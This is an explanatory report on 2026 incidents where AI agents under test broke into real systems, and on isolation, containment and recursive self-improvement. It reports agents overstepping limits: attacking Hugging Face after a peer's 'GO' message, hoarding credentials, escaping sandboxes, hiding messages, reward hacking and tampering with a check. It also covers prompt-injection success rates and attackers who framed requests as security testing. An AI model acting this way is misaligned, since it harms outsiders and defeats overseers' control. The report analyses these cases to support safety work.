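| None | OpenAI models and Hugging Face, July | Intruders on dozens of servers; some private data and credentials taken | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI made the link on 20 July, eight weeks after agents first got online |
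| None, but left open by mistake | Four Anthropic evaluations, from January | Several organisations breached; data and credentials taken | Anthropic, in later searches; about seven months for the oldest case |
| None, but left open by mistake | OpenAI model at Irregular | One real website breached | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July |
| None, but left open by mistake | Meta model at Irregular | One outside service breached | Meta disclosed it in early August and gave no dates for the breach |
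| Read only | OpenAI agents on the German wiki, May to July | Over 15,000 unwanted edits | A volunteer moderator, after nine days; the public, after more than three months |
| Full, on purpose | AISI's hacking test, July | None found | AISI's security team, after three days |
| Full, with written limits | Anthropic's web-page tasks, July | False murder tip in police records | Anthropic, after 72 days |

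The Hugging Face row is the only case in which an AI system defeated a barrier built to hold it, the kind of escape early writers on containment had in mind. The Irregular cases had no such barrier. On the wiki, agents with permission only to read found a way to use it to write, which suggests that read-only access is harder to enforce than it sounds. The two deliberate cases involved no technical breach, because the operators were relying on the agents to stay within the task.

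AISI detected the activity fastest and was the only operator in the table known to have caught it while it was still going on and before it harmed anyone. AISI had opened the connection itself, so it had less reason to be surprised than the others. Even so, the alarm came from general security monitoring, not from anything designed to watch the agents.

### Instructions from hostile pages

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page in a single stream of text. Developers mark which part is which and train the model to follow instructions from only some parts, but the model has to apply the distinction each time and sometimes gets it wrong.

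In the best-known early demonstration of the attack, in February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that text planted on a web page could take control of Microsoft's Bing chatbot when it read the page, and make it try to extract personal details from the user. The attacker never had to talk to the chatbot or touch the victim's computer. Few assistants at the time could do more than talk, so the attacker still had to persuade the victim through the chatbot. If an agent can send email and spend money, an attacker who takes control of it can do harm without persuading the victim of anything.

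Attackers' success rates now vary widely with the setting. According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. Attackers given 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, they failed every time, even with 200 attempts.

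If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would be practically certain to succeed. The lower figure implies that attacks nearly always fail in some situations and succeed quickly in others. A low average rate therefore offers little protection to a user whose task is one of the vulnerable ones. Anthropic has released several models since, so these numbers are probably out of date. The gap between the success rates for one attempt and for many is likely to last longer, because anyone can put up as many web pages as they like.

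None of the incidents in the table began with a hostile page, but two involved something similar. In AISI's test, the agent planted instructions where it reasoned that other people's AI coding tools might read and follow them. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, writing that its instructions didn't cover an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. No human attacker wrote that message, but the weakness is the same one that a hostile page exploits, because text from a source with no authority overrode the task that OpenAI had set.

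### Human attackers

Attackers can also give a connected agent a goal and let it search for vulnerable systems, write code to break into them and sort through what it finds. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code agent to try to break into about 30 organisations. The company estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

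By 2026 this was no longer unusual. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and assesses how much AI added to each attacker's speed, scale and depth. Anthropic thinks attackers can now carry out every stage of an operation faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. It considers this a bigger change than AI inventing new ways into systems, which it thinks gets too much attention from commentators. Anthropic sees only the attackers it catches using its own models, so the report can't show how common such attacks are overall.

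The 2025 attackers got Claude's help by telling it that it was doing legitimate security testing. The prompts in Irregular's exercises accidentally gave Claude much the same reassurance by describing real targets as part of a simulation. The situation in those tests was unusual, but a malicious user can create a similar one on purpose. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also warns that human attackers may start to use groups of autonomous agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

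Taking a laboratory's unreleased models off the internet does nothing to stop these attacks, because the attackers are customers using released models. Screening on those models limits the attackers, as do any defences their targets have.

### Did the agents go rogue?

Much of the press coverage used the word "rogue", as in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The word can mean that the agents had aims of their own, or only that they did things nobody had authorised. There is strong evidence that they acted without authorisation, but little evidence that they had their own aims.

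Anthropic at first thought its models had more or less done as asked. In the exercises, Claude was told to break into a system, told that everything was simulated, and given no limits on where it could look. In July the company therefore called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" (a harness is the software around a model) than to a failure of alignment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) likewise observed that both companies' models seemed to be trying to finish their assigned tests. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* blamed AISI for giving hacking agents internet access and relying on prompts to contain them. AISI partly agrees. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and errors in some of its prompts made the exercise look impossible without going out of bounds.

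Anthropic later changed its mind, and its reasons are the best evidence in the dispute. Mythos 5 had written early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the systems gave the date as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. To test whether this belief was driving the attack, Anthropic restarted the model from points in the transcript, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the targets were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

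The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence without the surrounding context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly when no task depended on its answer. Anthropic now describes the fault as biased reasoning combined with recklessness, and says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

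The other two models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had stopped of its own accord, but this was partly luck, because it kept going in most of the reruns.

The OpenAI transcripts also suggest that the agents weren't simply following instructions. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then continued. Others read the same message board, called the activity unethical and refused to join in. OpenAI hadn't given them different instructions, so the instructions can't fully explain why the other agents attacked.

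The hacking exercises can't explain this behavior either. OODA Loop's *What Happened* points out that OpenAI's models built their first message board during training, "without the excuse" of a hacking evaluation, and that training then continued on that basis. OpenAI's analysis is consistent with this. Over one training run that fed into the main model, agents probed their surroundings and contacted each other more and more often, and training reinforced the probing. The German wiki and Philadelphia incidents also happened during tasks other than hacking, which were looking things up and trying out web pages, respectively.

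Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the episode a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways nobody intended, and this reading fits most of what happened. Researchers call this behavior reward hacking. Training rewards a score, so the model learns to get the score by whatever means work. Such an agent can break into a company without any ambitions of its own if it is given a hard enough test and a way to reach somebody who might have the answers.

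In the Hugging Face case, some agents stopped working on their own exercises and spent their time collecting credentials and access that the group might find useful. One wrote, "We've diverged." The thesis of basic AI drives predicts roughly this behavior, since access helps with almost any goal. "Doing as asked" no longer describes this behavior well, but it is also a long way from a system with a plan to take power, because it lasted only days and the agents were still talking about how to pass the test.

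### From tests to ordinary use

The break-ins all happened under conditions that ordinary customers don't encounter. The AI systems were working on hacking tasks, and the developers had switched off safeguards that their products include. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Adding the ordinary ChatGPT product's instructions and tooling could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold.

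Impossible tasks also contributed to the problem. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Agents seldom gave up, and the longer they worked, the more extreme their methods became. The runs in Anthropic's four cases lasted between 10 and 34 hours. AISI saw a similar link between difficulty and overstepping but doesn't think difficulty explains everything, because some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly.

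The hundredfold drop is encouraging, although it comes from OpenAI's own test and concerns one kind of behaviour. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, raises the concern that the company confuses treating the symptoms of misalignment with reducing it. That criticism seems fair for this figure, because product instructions change what the model does without showing that it has become more trustworthy, and anyone who gets past them is using the same model. Still, the lower rate is what matters to a customer who uses the product as intended.

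Even a low rate of harm can produce many cases when use is heavy. Economists working with OpenAI counted about 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025. If, to use invented figures, 1 in 100 of those messages led to an action over a live connection, and 1 in a million such actions harmed an outsider, there would be 180 cases a week. Nobody has reported anything like that number, which suggests that the true rate is lower, that people don't notice most of the cases, or both.

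The published rates don't establish how often AI systems misbehave online. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of the 141,006 runs in its first search, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122, or about 1 in 12. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because AISI counted offences less serious than break-ins and gave every agent a working internet connection, while many of Anthropic's runs may never have had one. Neither rate can be applied to everyday uses, such as asking an assistant to book a train.

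AISI reports "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios". That is somewhat reassuring, but the October findings make it less so. Southern reports that they include cases from Anthropic's internal use of Claude as well as from tests, and internal use is much closer to what customers do. The false tip came from a small model that anyone can buy access to, working on a task unrelated to hacking.

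Outside checks on these incidents are still limited. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face case with two of its staff and one from Redwood. They spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July, which left out the earlier training incidents and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, thought those terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. Most of what is known about these incidents therefore comes from the companies whose models caused them, and several cases were discovered only because someone later read the logs.

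## Does keeping an AI system off the internet work, and what does it cost?

Cutting a model off from the internet protects outsiders well as long as the barrier holds. In 2026, barriers failed more often because somebody had left a connection open than because a model had broken through. In laboratories, isolation has caused some weeks of delay and taken a lot of engineering. Isolating a product that books flights or looks up today's news would remove most of what customers pay for. Developers have therefore isolated models during training and testing but left released models connected.

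### Five degrees of restriction

An agent on the open web can send any request to any site, including requests to log in, buy things, post messages and install software. Outsiders depend for protection on the model's behaviour, the developer's monitoring and their own defences.

The mildest restriction is a list of approved sites. A program between the agent and the network checks each request and refuses any address that isn't on the list. When OpenAI released its Codex coding agent in May 2025, the agent had no internet access while it worked. A month later OpenAI let users switch access on and limit it to sites they chose. A list stops an agent from contacting a stranger's server directly, but it also stops the agent from opening search results on unlisted sites. It doesn't control what happens on the approved sites. A coding agent usually needs a registry from which to install packages,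 so a developer might well approve PyPI, where Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package.

Read-only access lets an agent fetch pages but not submit anything. The agent can't fill in a form, place an order or ask a question on a forum, which rules out most errands. Read-only access would also have prevented the false murder tip. But it is hard to enforce, as the German wiki showed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which Claude got round the limits of a tool that fetched pages for it.

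An offline cache removes the live connection. APPSO's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, explains that OpenAI saves and indexes many real web pages for its models. The isolation holds only if the cache never fetches a missing page on request, because that would restore the live connection.

OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, a help page for the customer version, describes what users lose. ChatGPT can't open a page that OpenAI hasn't stored. Some copies are out of date, and pages that require a login or change with each visitor may be incomplete or missing. The results don't always show when OpenAI saved a page, so the company advises against using them to prove what a page said on a given date. It also warns that stored pages can still contain malicious instructions.

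An air gap removes every network link to the outside. This blocks remote attackers as well as the model, but the model can still damage the machines inside, and people still carry data in and out. Malicious software can also get in, as Stuxnet did when it damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges on a network that had no internet connection, an attack discovered in 2010. Staff have to bring in new documents and software updates by hand. Customers' software also can't call the model on the developer's servers, which is the usual commercial arrangement.

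OpenAI's older post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* calls "airgap" an "underspecified term" that plays down the compromises needed for services that must connect to something. The company preferred what it called flexible network isolation. After the Hugging Face break-in, security experts quoted in journalist Kyle Alspach's *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* said that ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough for the models best at hacking, and that tests may need a fully cordoned-off environment. One executive he quotes works for WWT, which offers customers a centre for such testing.

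### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed in 2026

OpenAI paused training in the summer because of both the break-in and Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI's internal Preparedness Framework committed the company to pausing development if a model presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and OpenAI had decided that Astra might. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety.

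During the pause, OpenAI began to separate its riskier work from the internet. It designed the new controls so that a model could not get out through a single compromised program or service, and announced them on 18 August while still installing them. *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程, 2026) reports that on 20 September a model in training got online anyway, through a misconfigured server, and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped its most advanced training for 11 days, until 1 October, according to *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026).

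Anthropic had paused some work too. It stopped outside organisations' hacking tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and for several weeks suspended the riskier parts of reinforcement learning. Anthropic concluded that it had been relying on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, where it needed several. The rules it published on 31 August therefore go well beyond removing the connection. Before a test, the evaluator should:

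- check that the sandbox really is sealed;
- have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox;
- confirm that the exercise can be solved;
- tell the model "You should not access the internet", which remains a valid instruction even if somebody has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.

The August rules allow exceptions. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first have to work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond the agreed limits.

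These rules covered only hacking tests. The cases that Anthropic published on 9 October included far more ordinary tasks, such as finding information online, and some involved websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effect. But they showed that keeping only hacking tests offline had been too narrow a rule, and Anthropic ended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. The change doesn't cover its employees' everyday use of Claude, for which Anthropic relies on monitoring, and on sandboxes or automatic checks for the most autonomous agents.

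On 23 October OpenAI announced that all reinforcement learning on its frontier models now used the offline cache. Models can still run code and operate a computer, but each task has its own list of permitted tools, files and services. Code runs in a restricted container inside a small virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A program that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, and firewalls surround the physical server.

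### Did the new barriers hold?

OpenAI tested its isolation measures by telling teams of its strongest models to escape, which used hundreds of billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Some agents escaped their virtual machines, and others passed messages between tasks that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The company fixed these flaws and sent corrections to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. This also helped the many other organisations that rely on the same software to isolate programs.

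Reports of the result differ slightly. Kitson writes that OpenAI says its monitoring now catches every attempt to get past the barriers. Constantin writes that the agents found no easy way out that the monitors would miss, which doesn't rule out a difficult one. Both report that OpenAI expects future models to find weaknesses it doesn't know about.

The exercise was harsher than normal training in one way, because OpenAI had ordered the agents to escape. APPSO notes that most of the tests of secret messaging also gave the agents hints, and that some commentators thought this made the results less alarming. A security test should favour the attacker, because if a well-informed agent fails, a less informed one of similar ability will probably fail too. But a well-informed agent's success doesn't mean a less informed one would succeed, so these successes don't show that a model would escape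 unprompted.

OpenAI's research clusters still need some outside connections for performance measurements, logs and identity checks, and in the tests agents found a way out through one of these supporting services. The barrier around a training run therefore depends on guarding each connection, and the September lapse shows how easily one of these safeguards can fail.

### Isolated models in government

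Governments have used isolated language models for several years. In May 2024 Microsoft said it had installed GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a cloud with no connection to the public internet. The model could read files there but couldn't learn from them. In June 2025 Anthropic announced versions of Claude for agencies working with classified material. OpenAI agreed that year to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The laboratory then moved Venado to a classified network.

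These agencies isolate the models to keep secrets from leaking, and would do so even if everyone fully trusted the AI. Still, their use of these models shows that a model without web access can be worth paying for. An intelligence analyst who wants to search and summarise a large collection of reports already has them, and most were never on the web.

They are weaker evidence that isolation can contain a model that is trying to escape. The models had finished training before they were installed, and nobody has publicly reported one attempting to escape. How much an air gap protects also depends on what is inside it. A classified network connects many computers, some far more sensitive than an ordinary company's, so an agent with broad permissions could do serious damage without reaching the public internet.

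### Released products stay connected

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* applies only to research and notes that a model in development may not have finished its safety training. The company's later plan, *Managing frontier AI risk*, also treats research separately. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes. When its own staff start to use a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. Once customers can use the model, the company relies on protections against misuse and misalignment.

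It makes sense to restrict a model most when its developer knows least about it, which is while it is still in the laboratory. But cutting off the laboratory does little to reduce total AI activity on the internet, because nearly all of it comes from products. A model trained offline also first encounters live websites after the strictest containment has ended, so its developer has to infer how it will behave online from how it behaved with copies of websites.

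Anthropic's October measure lasts until the company is confident that it can control its agents. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, the company also said that its alignment training is not yet good enough for skills such as searching and using a computer. This is awkward because Anthropic sells models that do both. It can reasonably reply that customers get a finished model with its safeguards on, but that reply applies better to the hacking cases than to the police tip, which came from a model already on sale.

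Some business customers can choose offline search for more protection, and some regulated workspaces use it by default. Losing live search may matter little for research on a stable subject, but OpenAI recommends live search, where the workspace permits it, for anything that depends on the latest information.

### What isolation does to tests and training

Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, argues that to measure what a model can do, testers need to get it "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". Human attackers can use the internet, so a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it is. The Next Web's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026), which quotes Lahav, points out that Irregular has a stake in the debate because its own configuration errors let models reach the internet. Irregular also sells tests, and realistic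 ones are presumably worth more.

A test sealed off from the internet would have missed the campaign that an agent ran against a software maintainer during an AI Security Institute test. But the maintainer was a real person who hadn't agreed to take part.

How much realism a test needs depends on what the tester wants to know. A copy of a vulnerable program is enough to show whether a model can exploit a particular flaw. A long campaign against strangers is harder to simulate, though staff or other models can play the strangers. In a similar test, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that rewarded cheating, then put it in scenarios where another language model invented the result of every action. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies, so a test with no internet connection can expose this kind of behaviour.

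Several publicly available Claude models behaved much better in the same simulations. That is reassuring only if models behave the same way in reality, and by then Claude models had broken into real companies.

Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, told The Next Web that it is already too late to keep models off the internet, since they are being tested there whether anyone intended it or not. This argument is much weaker than Lahav's. Several laboratories left connections open by accident, which is a reason to check connections but doesn't justify opening more.

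程 explains that frontier models need to practise finding information and operating websites, and that training would no longer resemble their later work if OpenAI removed those tasks altogether. With the cache, models can still practise reading, but they lose much of the practice in operating websites.

Training a model only on copies of websites might also teach it that nothing it does to a website affects anyone, since that is true throughout its training. Mythos 5 kept attacking real systems partly because it had decided that they were staged. Nobody has shown that offline training makes this mistake more common, but developers ought to test for it before they release a model trained this way.

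### Models already contain much of the web

Another objection is that isolation comes too late, because developers have already trained their models on an enormous amount of web text. Meta, for example, trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes of text at roughly four bytes per token. The largest model has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 0.8 terabytes at two bytes each. The model is about 75 times smaller than its training text, so it can't have kept everything, but it retains a great deal of information about programming, chemistry and how people behave.

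Disconnecting a model from the internet does not remove the knowledge it gained in training. If the worry is that a user will ask it for help with a weapon, an air gap helps only if it also keeps the user out. Isolation does prevent the model from getting recent information, such as software flaws discovered after its training, and from reaching systems it could attack.

Users lose less by disconnecting a model from the internet if it doesn't depend much on the web. A disconnected model can still explain a legal concept, translate a letter or write a program, because it doesn't need to look these things up.

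### Delay and competition

OpenAI says its security work has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The two stoppages add up to about 25 days, though they didn't cover exactly the same work. In August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold, and a significant number of other jobs were waiting for a move to more secure systems. The monitoring that now accompanies isolation uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. Anthropic's security effort began earlier, in April, before its July disclosures. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

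If only one company accepts these drawbacks, its rivals gain an advantage. The day after OpenAI announced its pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had suspended some of its own training. Axios also observed that neither company was stopping.

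So far, competition has affected the length and scope of the pauses more than whether they happen. By the end of October, both companies had taken some of their most sensitive work offline, within about two weeks of each other. Neither has done the same with its main products, whose customers would notice at once and could switch to a competitor.

### A proof that containment is impossible?

In 2021 the computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues published a paper called *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*. Its main result is that no program can always decide correctly whether another program will harm people. The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that the halting problem is unsolvable.

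The halting problem is to write a program, H, that can correctly determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If H existed, somebody could write another program, C, that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text. C then runs forever if H outputs "yes" and stops if H outputs "no". When C is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H's output says it will do, so H is wrong about C, which contradicts the assumption that H is always right.

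Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm detector would amount to the same impossible program:

1. Suppose a program called Harm can examine any program and its input, and always say correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program W that first runs T on I in a way that can't hurt anyone and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
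3. W harms people if T stops on I. If T runs for ever, W never reaches the harmful step.
4. Ask Harm about W. "Yes" means that T stops on I, and "no" means that it doesn't.
5. This would solve the halting problem for every T and I. Since nothing can do that, Harm can't exist.

The proof is sound, but it shows less than the paper's title claims. W doesn't have to be intelligent, so the theorem applies to ordinary software as much as to superintelligence. In the 1980s Fred Cohen used similar reasoning to show that no program can detect every computer virus without error. Antivirus software is still useful because it only has to catch most of the viruses people actually write.

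A checker can also avoid the contradiction by sometimes returning "unknown". A cautious developer then runs only the programs the checker has passed, and so rejects some harmless ones. Much more can be proved about software written with a proof in mind. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of a small operating system, meets its specification, assuming that the hardware and a few other parts work correctly.

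More importantly, a physical barrier doesn't depend on predicting what a program will do. A computer with no network connection can't send any request over the internet, harmful or harmless, so nobody has to tell them apart. The theorem rules out a perfect general test of programs, but it leaves open whether engineers can physically isolate a computer.

The theorem becomes relevant again when an isolated model writes software for use outside. Somebody has to decide whether that software is safe, and by the theorem, no automatic check can be right about every possible program. The reviewer can still reject any program whose safety is unclear. Text written for people poses a different problem, since it could persuade them to end the model's isolation.

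### What an imperfect barrier is good for

A barrier that sometimes fails can still be useful as one of several. If three barriers each stopped 9 in 10 attempts and failed independently, 1 attempt in 1,000 would get through all of them. Real failures tend to go together, because an agent skilled enough to pass the first barrier has a better chance of passing the next. If an agent that passed the first barrier then had an even chance at each of the other two, 1 attempt in 40 would get through. That is far worse than 1 in 1,000 but four times better than one barrier alone, so a developer should want barriers that fail for different reasons, such as a sealed network and a monitor that watches the model's actions.

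Isolation also makes monitoring easier, because any attempt to reach the internet from a sealed environment is suspicious, while an attack on the open web is a few requests among thousands of legitimate ones. In its own hacking tests, Anthropic now runs a program that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. It blocks these actions before they happen, ends the task and alerts a person.

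A barrier gives people more time to respond when the response depends on them. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something worrying. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A barrier that delays an agent by a few hours could therefore give them enough time. But even a response within an hour can be too slow, as the spread of Mythos 5's malicious package showed.

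Isolation should have fewer drawbacks as the offline copies of websites improve. A developer can reuse a stored page in any number of training runs, and can add the pages that its models most often fail to find. Working replicas of websites allow some of the actions that stored pages don't. In 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released WebArena, a test environment with its own online shop, discussion forum, code-hosting site and content-management system. An agent can place an order or post a message there without affecting a real business.

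Building replicas of the sites that matter is expensive, but AI systems can now do much of the programming. Information that changes by the minute, such as prices and news, is harder to copy, and so are the reactions of people who don't know they are talking to an AI. For these, a developer has to choose between an imitation and a live connection that someone monitors.

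## How could writing and running code let AI systems improve themselves?

An AI system that runs code can improve the software around itself, make later models cheaper to train, or carry out the research that produces them. AI systems already do all three to some extent. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the difference. It is still unclear whether progress would keep speeding up without more people and chips.

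The term "recursive self-improvement" causes confusion because it covers all of this. METR (2026) notes that some people use it whenever a model's abilities help to improve models, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth accelerate, or for research that needs no people. An agent that rewrites its own instructions meets the loosest definition but is no evidence that AI could run a laboratory.

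### Rewriting the agent around a fixed model

A model can edit the software around it, such as its instructions and its rules for retrying a failed step, as it would any other program. A typical loop has four steps:

1. The agent attempts a set of test tasks.
2. The model reads the record of what went wrong and proposes a change to the agent's code.
3. The changed agent attempts the tests.
4. The program keeps the new version if it works well enough, and the process starts again.

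The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented in May 2025, was a coding agent that modified its own code. Among other changes, it gave itself better tools for editing files. It kept an archive of earlier versions, so it could return to one that had looked unpromising. Over 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. The improved agent also did better than the original when the researchers gave it a different model.

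The agent improved less in a comparison run where the part of the system that proposed changes stayed fixed. This is evidence of self-improvement, because the agent became better at reprogramming itself as it became better at programming. But the underlying model never changed, which limits how far this process can go. The process also improves whatever the tests measure, which may not be what the designers wanted. In one experiment, an agent raised its score by tampering with the check for invented results.

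### Making training cheaper

An AI system can work on the programs that train its successors. Engineers give it one of these programs and a score to improve, such as the running time. The AI proposes many variations, a computer tests them, and the engineers install the best ones. The next model costs less to train, or is more capable for the same money, and may be better at finding further savings.

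Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from May 2025, used the company's Gemini models in this way. It sped up one calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%. Gemini had therefore helped to speed up its own training, but a developer would need 69 successive savings of 1% to halve the training time.

A more recent program called autoresearch made about 700 attempts overnight to speed up the training of a small model, and 20 of the changes were kept. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by 11% and still worked on a model with twice as many layers. Each attempt was cheap because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and testing 700 ideas on the largest models would cost far more.

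Some of these gains also run out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity, and so can at most double its speed. Parts of training that AI can't improve also limit the gains. If those parts take 50 days out of 100, eliminating all the other work would only halve the total time. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows.

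### Automating the whole of AI research

Making a known program faster is a small part of AI research. Researchers also choose what to investigate, design experiments, interpret ambiguous results, and decide which ideas are worth an expensive trial on a large model. In a fully automated laboratory, AI would do all of this, and each new model would take over the work from the previous one.

The three loops have different requirements:

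| Loop | Running code | Computing power | Human approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewriting the agent | Essential, because each version has to attempt the tests | Modest, since nobody trains a new model | Not needed for each change once people have set up the tests |
| Making training cheaper | Needed for automatic testing, though people could run the tests more slowly | Small for many tests, very large for the next model | A company can require it before installing a change or starting the main training run |
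| Automating all AI research | Essential | Very large, for experiments as well as training | Not needed for the research itself, but a company can still insist on it |

AI seems weakest at the parts of research that are hardest to score. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction depends heavily on this kind of judgement, and it can take months to learn whether the choice was good.

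### When would progress keep speeding up?

Each improvement to a machine may be harder to find than the last, so machines that design better machines would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, although I. J. Good thought it obvious that they would. The standard model of the problem compares how quickly research gets harder with how quickly AI speeds it up.

Software efficiency here means how much a given amount of computing power can achieve. Suppose that each doubling of total research effort, counting all the research ever done, yields *r* doublings of efficiency. To double efficiency once more, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the previous one. But if AI does the research, and doubling efficiency makes it work twice as fast, then:

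time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If *r* is below 1, each takes more. Starting from a first doubling of 12 months:

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 months | 22 months | About 53 years |
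| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | Just over 6 years |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement, so a modest difference in *r* has a very large effect. With *r* at 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about nine years. That can't happen, so *r* would have to fall as software approached its limits.

The calculation assumes that AI does all the research, that the number of chips stays the same, that *r* is constant, and that doubling efficiency doubles the speed of research. If people still do essential parts of the work, the speed-up is smaller. It could be larger if better software makes AI researchers cleverer as well as faster, or if a company earns more from its models and buys more chips.

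Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. Cunningham and colleagues show that, when growth is steady, the equivalent of *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In the studies they collect, yearly efficiency gains range from 2.5-fold, for training the largest models to predict text, to 10-fold, for the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples every year, roughly in line with their figures for staff and chips, *r* ranges from 0.8 to 2.1.

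*r* alone doesn't settle the question while people still do much of the research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore asked how much a more capable model raises the productivity of AI research. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that progress would keep accelerating by itself if each extra ECI point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them implied about 9% since coding agents appeared, which is below that threshold. But they think the figure has been rising, and they published it in September, before METR's findings at Anthropic.

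### Would experiments hold it back?

An AI system doing research may think of an idea in seconds and then wait days for a free computer to test it. If the number of chips stays the same, a million such systems could spend most of their time waiting.

This objection can reverse the result of the growth model. If thinking and experiments matter equally, and better software speeds up only the thinking, then doubling the speed of thinking makes research as a whole only about 1.4 times as fast. With *r* at 1.2, successive doublings then get longer, taking 12, 15 and 19 months, and *r* would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate.

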